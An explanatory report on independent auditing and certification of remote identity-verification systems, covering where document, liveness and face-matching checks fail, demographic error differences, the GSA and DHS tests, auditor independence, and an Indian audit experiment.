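# Independent audits and certificates for identity-verification systems: who should test them, what counts as proof, and what a certificate changes

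## How remote identity verification works and where it fails

Remote identity verification means checking online that a person is who they claim to be, usually by comparing a selfie with the photo on an identity document. Common uses include opening a bank account, applying for a loan and accessing government services (Fatima, Schuckers and colleagues, 2024, *A large-scale study of performance and equity of commercial remote identity verification*). A vendor makes the product, and a deployer is the business or agency that uses it to check its users. US federal agencies have had to follow the identity guidelines of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) since 2019, and matching a face to a document is one way to meet them. *Remote Identity Proofing* (2023), a joint paper by the French and German cybersecurity agencies, ANSSI and BSI, describes similar pressure in the European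 Union, where every member state must issue a digital identity wallet and needs some way to enrol its holders.

Remote identity-verification systems make mistakes, and some make more mistakes with people of a certain age, sex or skin tone. Specialists call such a gap in an error rate a demographic differential. One proposed remedy is to have an independent party audit the products and certify those that pass. But an auditor who tests the wrong part of a system will miss the fault, so this section first describes the parts.

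### One check, step by step

The user first photographs a driving licence or passport. Software then tests whether the document is genuine by checking that the layout fits that type of document, looking for signs of tampering, and comparing the printed details with the machine-readable strip or barcode. Using a photograph limits these checks. ANSSI and BSI point out that holograms do not show up properly in a photo and that ordinary video loses infrared and tactile features. They prefer reading the document's chip, but some EU countries restrict access to it. Germany, for example, reserves it for government services.

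An automated document check can reject many genuine documents and still meet the current NIST rules. *Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Abruzzi and colleagues, 2025) allows the check to reject up to one genuine document in ten, but allows the face comparison to reject no more than one matching pair in a hundred.

Next, the software cuts the portrait out of the document image and prompts the user to take a selfie. The portrait is small and may be years old. The selfie's quality depends on the user's phone, lighting and skill with a camera. A quality check may reject the selfie as too dark or blurred and prompt the user to take another.

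A liveness check then tests whether a real person is in front of the camera (called presentation attack detection in standards). Attackers hold up printed photos, wear silicone masks or play a video on a second screen. In an injection attack, they bypass the camera and feed manipulated images into the data stream. The check can also mistake a real applicant for a fake.

To compare the two faces, a neural network turns each into a template, a list of numbers that encodes identity, and the software scores how alike the templates are. Each vendor has its own scale. *Face Recognition*, a lecture by a NIST scientist (Grother, 2026), shows two products scoring the same pair of photos as a strong match, one at 6803.72 and the other at 0.4118. A score can be interpreted only against a threshold, the value at which the system declares the two images to be the same person. Grother describes choosing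 the threshold as a policy decision for the system's owner.

Some people fail remote verification and need another route. Temoshok and colleagues recommend, but do not require, that services offer a "trusted referee", a trained person who can assess unusual cases such as a recent change of name or a missing document. An applicant may also bring someone to vouch for them. ANSSI and BSI want trained operators to judge whether the applicant's behaviour and documents are consistent. But Grother rates software far better than people at judging whether two photos show the same unfamiliar person, especially when the reviewers are tired, hurried or looking at faces from an unfamiliar group. Human review is therefore useful for unusual cases, but a doubtful remedy for a weak face matcher.

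Each step in remote identity verification can reject legitimate users, and these rejections add up. If five steps each pass 98% of legitimate users, and the failures are independent, the end-to-end rejection rate is almost 10%. Fatima and colleagues measured this rate for five commercial products, which rejected between roughly a tenth and a half of legitimate participants. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019), in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*, NIST's large study of demographic effects, warn that a gap between groups can arise at any stage. In their example, a camera with too narrow a field of view crops the head of a very tall person, which causes a rejection at almost any later stage without any fault in the face recognition algorithm.

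### The two errors of a face matcher

A face matcher can wrongly reject or wrongly accept. The false non-match rate (FNMR) is the share of comparisons between two images of the same person that score below the threshold. The false match rate (FMR) is the share of comparisons between two different people that score at or above it. For a threshold T:

FNMR(T) = same-person scores below T ÷ all same-person scores

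FMR(T) = different-person scores at or above T ÷ all different-person scores

Testers who count whole transactions instead of single comparisons speak of the false reject rate and the false accept rate.

The figures in this table are invented. They suppose 1,000 same-person comparisons and 100,000 different-person comparisons, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Threshold | Same-person pairs rejected | FNMR | Different-person pairs accepted | FMR |
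|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 4 | 0.4% | 200 | 1 in 500 |
| 0.40 | 8 | 0.8% | 10 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 0.50 | 30 | 3% | 1 | 1 in 100,000 |

Raising the threshold from 0.40 to 0.50 cuts false matches to a tenth and almost quadruples false rejections. Only the middle row meets both limits set by Temoshok and colleagues, an FMR of 1 in 10,000 and an FNMR of 1 in 100. A buyer learns little from a false match rate alone, because a vendor can make it as low as it likes by raising the threshold.

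Nearly all products apply one threshold to everyone. Grother and colleagues fault academic studies that instead compare groups' false rejection rates at an equal false match rate. That method in effect gives each group its own threshold and hides how much the groups' false match rates differ in a real product. An auditor needs each group's false match and false rejection rates at the threshold the deployer uses.

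### Why the errors differ between groups

The table also shows how a differential arises. Suppose poor lighting lowers the same-person scores of people with dark skin by 0.10. At a threshold of 0.40, their false non-match rate is then the one the table gives for 0.50, which is 3% instead of 0.8%. Or suppose the network separates the faces of another group less well, so that scores between different members run 0.10 higher. Their false match rate at 0.40 rises to 1 in 500, twenty times higher, while their false non-match rate stays the same.

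NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, the results page of its continuing benchmark, traces demographic differences in false rejections and false matches to different causes. False rejections depend strongly on image quality. Under-exposure hides facial features in dark skin, over-exposure hides them in fair skin, and a camera not adjusted for a very tall or very short person records the face at an angle. False match rates differ between groups even with excellent photographs, because some algorithms give systematically higher similarity scores to pairs of different people from one group than from another.

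The evidence on image quality is fairly good. In police mugshots, which come from equipment designed to photograph all races well, Grother and colleagues found the lowest false non-match rates for Black faces. In poorer border-crossing photos, people born in Africa and the Caribbean generally had higher false non-match rates than others. This contrast is only suggestive, because the two sets of photos showed different people and were taken for different purposes. The time between photos may also explain part of the mugshot result.

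*Lights, Camera, Matching* (Pangelinan, Bezold and colleagues, 2025) came closer to isolating the effect of lighting. It used mugshots of white and African American women. The white women had lower similarity scores between photos of the same person, and many of their photos were overexposed. The researchers then selected pairs in which the face was about equally bright in both photos. Among the thousand pairs from each group that were closest in brightness, the distance between the two groups' score distributions shrank by 46.8%. Selecting pairs by how brightness was spread across the face shrank it by up to 57.6%. Lighting may therefore account for about half of the gap in this set. The study covered only women and one matcher, and it measured scores, not rejections at a threshold.

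Software that screens photos for quality can itself introduce a disparity between skin tones. Exposure is usually measured from facial skin, so the measurement has to account for true skin tone, which software cannot reliably estimate from a photo. *Eye Sclera for Fair Face Image Quality Assessment* (2025) proposes measuring the white of the eye instead.

Age affects verification partly because faces change quickly in the teens, so an old portrait on a document may no longer resemble its owner. Grother reports a test in which one algorithm searched a gallery of 1.6 million for people who had been enrolled in their early teens ten years earlier. It missed 15.5% of the girls and 22.3% of the boys. Comparing two photos is easier than searching a gallery, but the same changes in the face affect both.

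The causes of uneven false match rates are less settled. NIST names under-representation in the training images as one possibility, but its 2019 study did not try to establish causes and did not relate errors to skin tone. Grother and colleagues found some support for this explanation in a number of algorithms developed in China, presumably trained on more East Asian faces, which had low false match rates on those faces. Yet Pangelinan and colleagues note that balancing the number of people or images per group in training does not appear to balance accuracy in tests. Both findings may hold, since developers in different countries differ in more than the number of people or images they use from each group. A vendor's assurance that its training data is balanced is therefore a poor substitute for measured results.

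The two causes are not fully separate either. Grother shows that false matches rise when resolution is very low or heads are turned, and Pangelinan and colleagues earlier found that pairs of strangers match falsely more often when both photos are too dark or both are too bright. Some groups also have higher rates of both errors. *Exploring Causes of Demographic Variations In Face Recognition Accuracy* (2023) describes a consensus that accuracy is lower for women, who often have a higher false match rate and a higher false non-match rate. Changing the threshold cannot fix this, because it would reduce one error by increasing the other.

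### Who bears each error

A false rejection shuts out a legitimate user. Grother and colleagues describe it as an inconvenience that a second attempt usually fixes, which is fair when a phone fails to unlock or a selfie is taken in a dark hallway. That description understates the problem for someone whose passport photo is nine years old or whose camera under-exposes their skin every time, because the second attempt repeats the conditions of the first. If the check controls access to a benefit payment or a bank account, that person goes without until a human reviews the case, if the deployer provides a reviewer at all.

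A false match lets an impostor in. This weakens the deployer's security, and the person named on the document may find an account or a loan in their name. Because that person was not present for the check, Temoshok and colleagues require the service to send a notice to a validated address after each successful check and to explain how the recipient can dispute it.

At the error rates in the middle row of the table, if 100 of 100,000 applicants are impostors showing their own faces, the matcher wrongly rejects about 800 legitimate people and has about a 1 in 100 chance of accepting even one impostor. Real attackers do better, since they can choose a stolen document whose owner looks like them, or use a mask or a deepfake. Still, users will encounter false rejections more often than false matches, which are also harder to notice. An audit that counts only false rejections could pass a product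 that leaves one group much more open to impersonation.

### What people mean by an audit

Strictly, an audit is an examination of a system against stated criteria by someone other than its maker, but people use the word for at least four activities.

A benchmark ranks algorithms on a common set of data. In NIST's Face Recognition Technology Evaluation, developers submit software and NIST runs it on photographs that the developers never see. The international standard for biometric testing calls this kind of test, which runs an algorithm on stored images, a technology test. NIST's evaluation is free, repeatable and public, but it covers only the comparison step, not document or liveness checks. The algorithms in the 2019 study were prototypes that customers could not necessarily buy. Grother states that the benchmarks are not certification.

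In a laboratory test, staff examine a product under set conditions. They may attack the liveness check with masks and printed photos, or they may run a scenario test, in which volunteers go through the whole process. Fatima and colleagues ran a scenario test with 3,991 people, although the participants used their own phones in their own surroundings. An operational test measures a system in real use.

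An assessment of an organisation's practices covers its documents, staff and records. Temoshok and colleagues require each identity service to document, among many other things, how it trains its reviewers, what it does when a check fails and how it tells customers about a change of algorithm. An assessor can then check whether the service does what it has documented. But a service may follow all its procedures and still use a matcher that works poorly for older women.

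Outsiders sometimes investigate without the vendor's help. In 2022 the Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association, showed that simple computer graphics could alter the document in a video identity check. ANSSI and BSI cite this result as a reason to limit trust in the method. Outsiders are independent of the vendor, but they can test only what they can access, and others may apply their findings too broadly. Researchers at MIT found that publicly accessible services for guessing a person's gender did badly on Black women. Grother and colleagues complain that many writers then cited this finding against face recognition, which is different software that performs a different task.

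A certificate normally depends on three bodies. A laboratory tests the product or service and writes a report. A certification body reviews that report and whatever else the scheme requires, decides whether the product or service meets a named standard, and issues the certificate if it does. An accreditation body examines the laboratory and the certification body, but not the product, and recognises each as competent for particular kinds of work.

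Marketing can make these roles hard to tell apart. IDVerse, a vendor, describes its liveness check as "certified" to an international standard by two "NIST accredited biometric testing labs". The accreditation covers the laboratories' competence to run a type of test and does not mean that NIST approved the product. It is also unclear from the description whether a separate certification body reviewed the labs' findings. The standard, ISO/IEC 30107-3, concerns attacks on the liveness check. A product can perform perfectly in that testing and still reject genuine documents or match faces less accurately for some groups than for others.

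## Deciding what the audit should cover

An audit can cover the face-matching algorithm alone, the complete product as the vendor supplies it, or the product as one deployer has set it up. Whoever commissions the audit has to choose first, because the scope determines which errors the auditor can find. Testing the algorithm alone is cheapest, but it leaves out most of the steps where legitimate users fail.

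### Algorithm, product or deployment

An auditor who examines only the algorithm usually runs a technology test. With a large enough collection of stored photographs, the auditor can make millions of comparisons without recruiting anyone. That is enough to measure a false match rate of 1 in 10,000 for each group, and the auditor can repeat the test whenever the vendor changes the software. But the test misses failures outside the matcher, such as document photos too blurred to read or a liveness check that mistakes a user for a mask. These failures can cause more errors than the matcher does. In the study that Fatima and colleagues ran with the US General Services Administration (GSA), three of the five commercial products used matching algorithms that NIST had benchmarked, yet even the best of the five rejected about one in ten legitimate users.

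To see those failures, the auditor needs a scenario test with volunteers that counts every rejection, whichever step caused it. False matches are harder to measure this way, since a few thousand volunteers cannot stage enough impostor attempts to reveal an error that happens once in 10,000. The auditor can partly solve this by keeping the volunteers' images and comparing each selfie with other people's documents, which is a technology test on new photographs.

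A product test normally uses the vendor's settings. If a deployer then raises the threshold, allows fewer attempts or accepts documents that nobody tested, the measured error rates no longer describe what its users experience.

An operational test also counts the people who give up halfway. But the auditor seldom knows which applicants were impostors, because a rejected applicant may be one, and an impostor who succeeds looks like any other customer in the records. Many deployers also don't record their users' ethnicity or skin tone, so the auditor cannot calculate rates for those groups. Records of real use are good evidence about abandoned applications, repeat attempts and waiting times, but poor evidence about error rates.

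A deployer therefore does best to combine the three: a scenario test with its own settings to measure rejections, a technology test at its own threshold to measure false matches, and its own records to track what happens to people who fail or give up. A vendor with hundreds of customers cannot pay to audit each customer's settings, so it may reasonably commission one audit of the standard product. Customers should then treat the result as evidence about the standard settings only.

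### The GSA study of five complete products

GSA runs Login.gov, the sign-in service for many US government websites, and wanted to know whether remote verification would keep some groups from public services. It bought 11 identity-checking products and put five through this test, choosing them for timing and technical compatibility. The five are not a representative sample of the market.

Recruitment ran from August 2023 to April 2024, through community outreach, social media and survey panels. GSA set a target of 4,000 so that it would have equal numbers of Asian American and Pacific Islander, American Indian, Black, Hispanic and white participants, according to its article *Equity Study reaches 4000 participants*. In the end, 3,991 people completed the study. They reported their own age, gender and ethnicity, and picked their skin tone from the ten shades of the Monk scale, which the researchers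 grouped into three bands.

Each participant used their own phone to photograph an identity document and take a selfie for each of five products, in random order. The researchers hid the vendors' branding as far as they could and did not tell participants whether they had passed. They also included some transactions they knew were fraudulent, so that a vendor could not do well by tuning its product to accept everybody.

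The rejection rate of a small group moves about by chance, so the researchers needed a margin within which to ignore differences. They calculated it for each product by bootstrapping, which means resampling the study's own data:

1. Draw a new sample of the same size from the participants at random, so that some people appear more than once and others not at all.
2. Recalculate the rejection rate of every group, and note the largest change in any of them from the rate originally observed.
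3. Repeat this 1,000 times, and take as the margin M a value that only the most extreme of those largest changes exceed.

In the study, a product counted as inequitable if any group's rate differed from the product's average by more than M. Taking the largest change across all groups matters because the study compared 13 groups (five ethnic groups, two genders, three age bands and three skin-tone bands), and with that many comparisons one group could easily stand out by chance.

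The vendors appear under animal names.

| Product | Average rejection rate | Margin (percentage points) | Range allowed for each group | Groups outside the range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marmot | 10.5% | 4.5 | 6.0–15.0% | None |
| Badger | 14.3% | 7.9 | 6.4–22.2% | None |
| Wombat | 14.6% | 4.9 | 9.7–19.5% | Asian American and Pacific Islander, rejected less often |
| Dingo | 15.8% | 5.5 | 10.3–21.3% | Black participants and those with the darkest skin (Monk 7–10), rejected more often |
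| Hedgehog | 53.1% | 8.2 | 44.9–61.3% | None reported |

(The paper prints Hedgehog's upper limit as 63.1%, which does not fit its own margin.)

Hedgehog rejected more than half of all legitimate users, but Fatima and colleagues report no group outside its range, so it was equitable by their definition. They still count only Marmot and Badger as equitable products, and set Hedgehog apart for its poor overall performance.

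An auditor must judge equal treatment and good performance separately. If the five ethnic groups were about equal in size, as GSA intended, Dingo rejected at most about 38% of its Black participants, because its average was 15.8% and no other ethnic group's rate fell below 10.3%. Hedgehog, if no group fell outside its range, rejected at least 44.9% of every group. A Black applicant would therefore have had a better chance with Dingo, even though it treated Black people unequally, than with Hedgehog, which performed poorly for every group. An audit needs both a maximum rejection rate that applies to every group and a maximum gap between groups.

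Groups could also fare unequally without a flag. Marmot could have rejected 6% of one group and 15% of another without being flagged. Badger's range ran up to 22.2%, so it could have rejected 22% of a group and passed, while Dingo would have been flagged for the same rate. The researchers note that Badger, Wombat and Hedgehog all had rates near their upper limits for people with the darkest skin. That group had only 576 members, and small groups widen the margin, as the section on test size discusses. The safest reading is that Dingo had a problem with dark skin and that three of the other four products may have had one too.

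The averages leave out everyone who abandoned the study before finishing all five products. Those people were probably less at ease with the technology, so the true rejection rates may be higher. But they could instead be lower, because participants did not know when they had failed and so could not try again, as a real user might. The published results also do not include errors on fraudulent transactions, so a buyer cannot tell whether Marmot rejected the fewest legitimate people because it was the best product or because it was the most lenient.

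The largest gap in the published results is that they do not show which step caused each rejection. GSA said it would examine each step for demographic trends and check whether people with newer or more expensive phones were rejected less often. According to Nextgov/FCW's *GSA testing finds variations in the accuracy of digital ID verification tech*, the agency expected to release a final report with this analysis in 2025. It does not appear to have done so. Without it, nobody outside the project knows whether Dingo's darker-skinned participants failed because the camera under-exposed their selfies, which better on-screen instructions might fix, or because the matcher scored them badly, which would require a different matcher. An auditor can avoid this gap by requiring the vendor, before the test begins, to log which step rejected each person.

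### Homeland Security's tests of the separate parts

The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) took the opposite approach and tested the parts one at a time at its Maryland Test Facility. The first round was the Remote Identity Validation Technology Demonstration, and the second, in 2025, was the Remote Identity Validation Rally. For each measure in the Rally, DHS set a minimum level and a stricter goal.

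Document checks did worst. *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective*, from the trade news site Biometric Update, describes seven systems that examined documents from Maryland and California, along with forgeries from a DHS investigators' laboratory. Four systems rejected too many genuine documents to reach the minimum level, and five accepted too many forgeries. One rejected more than 97% of genuine documents and still accepted over 10% of the forged ones. Only one system reached the minimum on every measure. The article gives no results by demographic group, and results from two states' documents are weak evidence of how the systems would treat applicants who hold a licence from elsewhere. If those applicants are mostly recent arrivals, a system that handles their documents poorly will produce a demographic differential even if its face recognition is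 not at fault.

DHS tested 12 passive liveness systems, which judge an ordinary selfie, and six active ones, which ask the user to do something such as blink or turn their head. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable* reports that eight of the passive systems let enough real users through, but only one of the 12 stopped enough attacks. Of the active systems, two let enough real users through and three stopped enough attacks. One of those three blocked every attack but turned away about 6% of real users, above the 5% limit, a failure that an audit measuring only attacks would have missed. The article gives no liveness results by demographic group.

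Face matching did best in the Rally. The matching test used 1,632 volunteers, according to Mobile ID World's *DHS RIVR Tests Selfie Verification and Liveness Detection on Consumer Smartphones*. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show targeted selfie biometric spoof attacks divide the field* reports that ten of the 16 systems reached all the minimum levels and five reached all the goals. But three systems wrongly rejected more than half of the matching pairs. Yevgeniy Sirotin, a scientist at the test facility, thought the cause might be their configuration or trouble processing the images.

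Two of the matching results affect what the audit should cover. The first is that some systems failed to find and cut out the portrait on the document before the comparison, and for a couple of vendors these failures differed between demographic groups. A technology test that starts from cropped portraits would miss these failures. The same problem appeared in the earlier Demonstration. Biometric Update's *DHS selfie biometrics evaluation for remote IDV shows range in performance* describes many systems that struggled to extract a usable face from the document, often because the image was rotated, while the more effective systems performed consistently across demographic groups.

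The second concerns the choice of impostors. When the impostor was demographically similar to the document's owner, the median system made 11 times as many false matches. At that ratio, a matcher that accepts 1 in 10,000 impostors overall would accept about 1 in 900 similar ones. Ten of the 16 systems reached all the minimum levels in the main test, but only seven had acceptable false match rates against similar impostors, so at least three of the ten failed this harder test. An audit that pairs people at random, including young men with old women, will make almost any matcher look safer than it is.

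DHS also worked out how the parts from the first round would perform together. SAIC's *A ‘Real’ Look at Evaluating Biometric and Identity Systems for Remote Identity* (2026) reports that, across 3,024 combinations of document check, liveness check and matcher, the median combination accepted 46% of genuine users, and fewer than 1% met the targets for both security and ease of use. Arun Vemury, who directs the DHS biometrics centre, said in Biometric Update's *Remote selfie verification challenges raise questions about US fraud reduction plans* that only 5% of the combinations accepted at least 90% of genuine users.

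Those figures look far worse than GSA's, where the median product accepted about 85%. SAIC, whose laboratory ran tests for DHS, sells such tests and gains from alarming numbers, but the arithmetic is unsurprising. Three parts that each pass 77% of genuine users will together pass 46%, if their failures are independent. Presumably nobody sells most of the 3,024 combinations, since a competent vendor would not pair a good matcher with a document check that rejects nearly everything. The 46% is therefore more useful as a warning about assembling a system from parts than as an estimate of how often real products accept genuine users.

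Multiplying component results can also overstate the rejection rate. If two steps each reject 10% of users and the failures are independent, the pair rejects 19%. If the same people fail both steps because their selfies are dark, the pair rejects only 10%, but it rejects those people every time. Component tests are the right way to find which part is at fault, but only a test of the whole product measures the end-to-end rejection rate.

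The result of even a careful component test depends on the test conditions. Howard, Plesh and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Presentation Attack Detection in Remote Identity Validation Scenarios*, tested nine commercial passive liveness checks on images of 634 volunteers, each of whom used three models of smartphone. The vendors had set their products to reject 1% of real users. In good office light, with staff guiding the volunteers, seven of the nine products rejected fewer than 3% on all three phones. Four did when the volunteers followed instructions on the screen instead, and only one did in near darkness. One product made no errors in office light, but in the dark it rejected 66% of real users on an iPhone 14 and 4% on a Samsung Galaxy S22.

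The researchers estimate that error rates varied almost as much between phones as between vendors. An audit on one good phone in a bright room would therefore have approved several products that fail people at home in the evening. Howard and colleagues measured their volunteers' skin tone with an instrument but report no error rates by group, so the study doesn't show whether poor light and dark skin together cause more rejections than either does alone. Any audit of demographic differences should test that combination.

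### A scope statement for one deployer

A scope statement puts these choices in writing before the auditor starts work, so neither the vendor nor the deployer can later swap a hard condition for an easy one. The example below is for an imagined state agency that pays unemployment benefits and verifies applicants through a phone app. The version numbers and limits are invented.

Several lines differ from the studies above. GSA's oldest age band began at 51, which groups people in their fifties with 85-year-olds, so the agency splits it. The agency also counts people who give up, and tests its human reviewers at the threshold it uses. *Detection of false positives by human reviewers depends on the face recognition algorithm and its security configuration* (2026) found that people can catch false matches made by current commercial algorithms, but are less likely to do so when the threshold is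 stricter. This is probably because only close lookalikes get past a strict threshold. An agency that raises its threshold therefore cannot assume that its reviewers will still catch the same share of the remaining false matches.

| Item | What the agency and the auditor agree |
|---|---|
| Product | The auditor tests the agency's app, version 4.2, with document check 3.1, liveness check 2.0 and face matcher 7.3. |
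| Settings | The face threshold is 0.40 on the vendor's scale. Users get three attempts. Neither the vendor nor the auditor changes any setting during the test. |
| Conditions | Participants use the app at home without help. A smaller group repeats the check in dim light under supervision. |
| Devices | Participants use their own phones. At least a third of the phones are more than four years old or were among the cheapest on sale. |
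| Documents | The test includes driving licences and identity cards from the agency's own state and four neighbouring states, and US passports. At least a fifth of the portraits are more than seven years old. |
| Groups | The auditor reports results by sex, ethnicity, age (18–30, 31–50, 51–69, 70 and over) and measured skin tone, and separately for women with dark skin and for people over 70 with dark skin. |
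| Legitimate users | The auditor reports the share whom any step turns away after three attempts, and the step responsible. People who give up appear as a separate figure for each group. |
| Impostors | The auditor measures false matches within each group, pairing people of the same sex, ethnicity and age band. The auditor also tries forged documents, masks, replayed videos and injected images. |
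| Limits | The product fails if it turns away more than 10% of any group, or if any group's rate is more than 3 percentage points above the average. The auditor also applies a maximum false match rate to every group. |
| Fallback route | Anyone whom the app rejects can book a video call with a trained reviewer or visit an office. The auditor reports how many people in each group complete this route and how long they wait, and tests whether reviewers accept impostors. |
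| Outside the scope | The audit does not cover later versions, other settings or other agencies that use the same product. |

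## Choosing the auditor

The benefits agency in the example above has its scope statement and now needs someone to run the test. It could turn to a government laboratory, an accredited commercial laboratory, a certification body, academics or campaigners, a regulator, or a consultancy hired by the vendor. Usually, only auditors who work for a product's vendor get good access to it. The agency can get both access and independence only if it takes over some decisions that vendors normally make: who picks the auditor, who pays, and who may publish.

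### The candidates

| Auditor | Competence | Access to the system | Who pays | Who picks the auditor | Who may publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government laboratory, such as NIST | Very strong on face matching | Runs the vendor's software as a sealed unit | Taxpayers | Nobody; vendors submit software to the one laboratory | The laboratory |
| Accredited commercial laboratory | Strong on the tests that its accreditation names | The complete product, under contract | Usually the vendor | Usually the vendor | Usually the vendor |
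| Certification body | Strong on judging evidence against a standard | Laboratory reports and the vendor's documents | The vendor | The vendor, by choosing a scheme | The body lists what it certified; the vendor advertises it |
| Academics and civil society | Varies widely | What any member of the public can use, unless someone grants more | Grants and donations | They pick themselves | They do, at some legal risk |
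| Regulator | Strong legal powers, often few technical staff | Whatever the law lets it demand | Taxpayers or a levy | The law | The regulator, within confidentiality rules |
| Consultancy hired by the vendor | Strong on documents and procedures, uneven on biometrics | What the vendor allows | The vendor | The vendor | The vendor |

NIST is the most independent of the technically strong candidates. It publishes results under the vendors' names. Grother describes the tests as "black box", meaning NIST runs the software without learning how it works, so vendors keep their trade secrets. But an agency cannot order a NIST benchmark of its own app with its own settings. NIST also chooses what to measure, and an auditor with no ties to vendors can still overlook a problem. Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022) complain in *Outsider Oversight*, a comparison of audit systems in many industries, that NIST's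 regular benchmark did not measure demographic differences until 2019, after the MIT researchers had published their findings on gender-guessing software.

A commercial laboratory can test a complete product on recruited volunteers. Since 2024, an international standard, ISO/IEC 19795-10, has covered how to measure differences in a biometric system's performance between demographic groups. Biometric Update's *iBeta expands biometrics testing to demographic bias* describes such a test by the laboratory iBeta, which recruits extra volunteers to enlarge each age, gender and skin-tone group. It then checks whether the groups' results are comparable after allowing for statistical uncertainty. NIST's laboratory accreditation programme, NVLAP, has accredited iBeta for this test. According to Biometric Update's *BixeLab joins FIDO Face Verification program, certifies Aware*, BixeLab was the first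 laboratory in the world with that accreditation and is one of only three that NVLAP has accredited to evaluate biometric systems.

Accreditation matters because testers have to interpret the standards. Speakers on a panel described in the Biometrics Institute's *Beyond the algorithm* (2026) wanted laboratories to prove their competence under ISO/IEC 17025, the general standard for testing laboratories. They said the standards for new threats such as injection attacks still need detailed interpretation. Four of the five organisations on the panel sell tests, but evidence from other fields supports their view. Raji and colleagues cite a study in which food-safety inspectors who observed the same conditions disagreed 60% of the time on how to apply the health code. In a randomised trial, training and peer review made inspections more accurate and consistent.

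ISO/IEC 17025 also requires laboratories to be impartial, but clients can still choose and pay them. When BixeLab tested a product from the vendor Aware, the published results included a false non-match rate of zero, and BixeLab's chief executive praised Aware's "leadership". Nothing suggests the test was lax, but Biometric Update's report gives no false match rate, so the zero may only reflect a lenient threshold.

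Certification bodies mostly judge laboratories' reports. The FIDO Alliance, an industry association, also accredits the laboratories that test products for its certificates, according to its *FIDO Biometrics Requirements* (2025).

Some certification bodies sell assessments of their own. The British Standards Institution (BSI), which is unrelated to the German agency with the same initials, evaluated face recognition software from Corsight, a supplier to police forces. Biometric Update's *Corsight first to complete BSI’s AI facial recognition trustworthiness evaluation* relies on Corsight's announcement and gives no error rates. It lists four documents as the basis of the evaluation, on bias in AI systems, the robustness of neural networks, the assessment of machine learning and, oddly, medical imaging for 3D printing, but not ISO/IEC 19795-10. Two of the four are ISO technical reports, which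 give information but set no requirements, so a product cannot pass or fail them. The evaluation may have been thorough, but a buyer cannot learn from the announcement how often the software makes mistakes or for which people.

A regulator can demand records that laboratories never see, such as how many applicants a bank rejected and how many complained, but it usually has too few specialists. Raji and colleagues cite a 2022 US bill that called for 75 new posts at the Federal Trade Commission to address this shortage. They also note that the Food and Drug Administration, despite its long experience of inspections, largely defers to companies' own benchmarks when it assesses medical AI. Most regulators would do better to appoint a laboratory than to test products themselves.

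Consultancies have the weakest position, as HireVue's audit shows. HireVue, which sells software that assesses job candidates, hired the consultancy ORCAA to do the audit. ORCAA interviewed people inside and outside the company, but according to Raji and colleagues it reviewed the documentation of only one assessment and did not independently evaluate the data or models. HireVue controlled the publicity and made readers sign a confidentiality agreement before seeing the report.

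### Independence as a set of conditions

Many of these auditors call their work "third-party", but definitions of the term differ. Raji and colleagues apply it to any ostensibly independent body engaged to audit a company, even if that company pays. Costanza-Chock and colleagues (2022), in *Who Audits the Auditors?*, reserve it for auditors who have no contract with the company. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) likewise classes hired contractors, including the "big four" accounting firms, as second-party auditors. A laboratory hired by a vendor is therefore third-party by one definition and second-party by another.

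A buyer can ignore the label and check the arrangement itself.

| Condition | What to ask for | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | The letter that appointed the auditor | The vendor chose it, perhaps after another auditor failed the product |
| Payment | The fee and its terms | Part of the fee depends on a pass, or the fee is too low to pay for the work |
| Other business | Everything else the auditor has sold to the vendor in three years | The auditor also advised the vendor on how to pass |
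| Length of relationship | Dates and staff of earlier audits | The same team has tested the vendor's products for years |
| Scope | Dated drafts of the test plan | The vendor removed a group, a document type or a lighting condition |
| Access | What the auditor requested and what it received | The vendor supplied its own results in place of access |
| Publication | The contract's clause on publication | The vendor can approve, delay or withhold the report |
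| Supervision | The name of whoever re-checks the auditor's work | Nobody does |

Raji and colleagues collect evidence from other industries for most of these conditions. Car owners who can choose their emissions tester tend to leave stations that fail their cars, and stations with more services to sell pass more cars that should fail. An analysis of nearly 17,000 audits of factories and other suppliers found that auditors were more lenient with sites they had inspected before. The evidence for forcing companies to change auditors is mixed, because a new auditor has weaker ties to the client but also knows less about its business. Much of this research compares auditors who also differ in other ways, so it cannot firmly establish cause, but a randomised experiment in India provides better evidence.

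### The experiment in Gujarat

Since 1996, highly polluting factories in the Indian state of Gujarat have had to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each factory hired and paid its own auditor. The safeguards were strict on paper. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years, no firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and an auditor that filed a false report could lose its certification.

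Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement over two years. They took all 473 factories in two regions that were subject to the audit rule, and for a random half of them changed four things:

1. The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to use it.
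2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, about $900 at the time. Factories under the old rules paid about 24,000 rupees on average, which was less than a proper audit cost.
3. Engineers from independent colleges re-measured a random fifth of the auditors' readings. Auditors knew the odds, but the visits were unannounced.
4. In the second year, auditors whose readings agreed better with the re-checks earned more.

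The researchers also re-checked some factories that were under the old rules, and found that their auditors had often made up the numbers. For particles in boiler smoke, auditors reported that 7% of these factories were above the legal limit, while the researchers found that 59% were. Almost three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, compared with 19% of the re-checks. Across all pollutants, 29% of audit readings falsely showed compliance.

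The new arrangement cut such false reports by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both sets of rules at the same time reported more truthfully under the new ones, so better incentives, not better auditors, explain most of the change. Some false reporting continued. Under the new rules, 39% of the auditors' particle readings fell just below the limit, compared with 14% of the re-checks.

The factories also polluted less. Average emissions fell by 0.21 standard deviations, or 28% according to *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary from J-PAL, the research network to which the study's authors belong. The size of the fall is uncertain because a few extremely dirty factories under the old rules affect the average. When Duflo and colleagues capped the highest readings, the estimate dropped to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

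The improvement came mainly in water pollution and at the dirtiest factories. The share of readings within the legal limits rose by less than three percentage points, which could be chance. This pattern probably arose because honest reports changed what factories did only where the regulator was likely to punish them. The regulator threatened closure or cut off the electricity in over 70% of cases where a factory exceeded a limit more than tenfold, but in under 10% of cases where a factory exceeded it by less than half.

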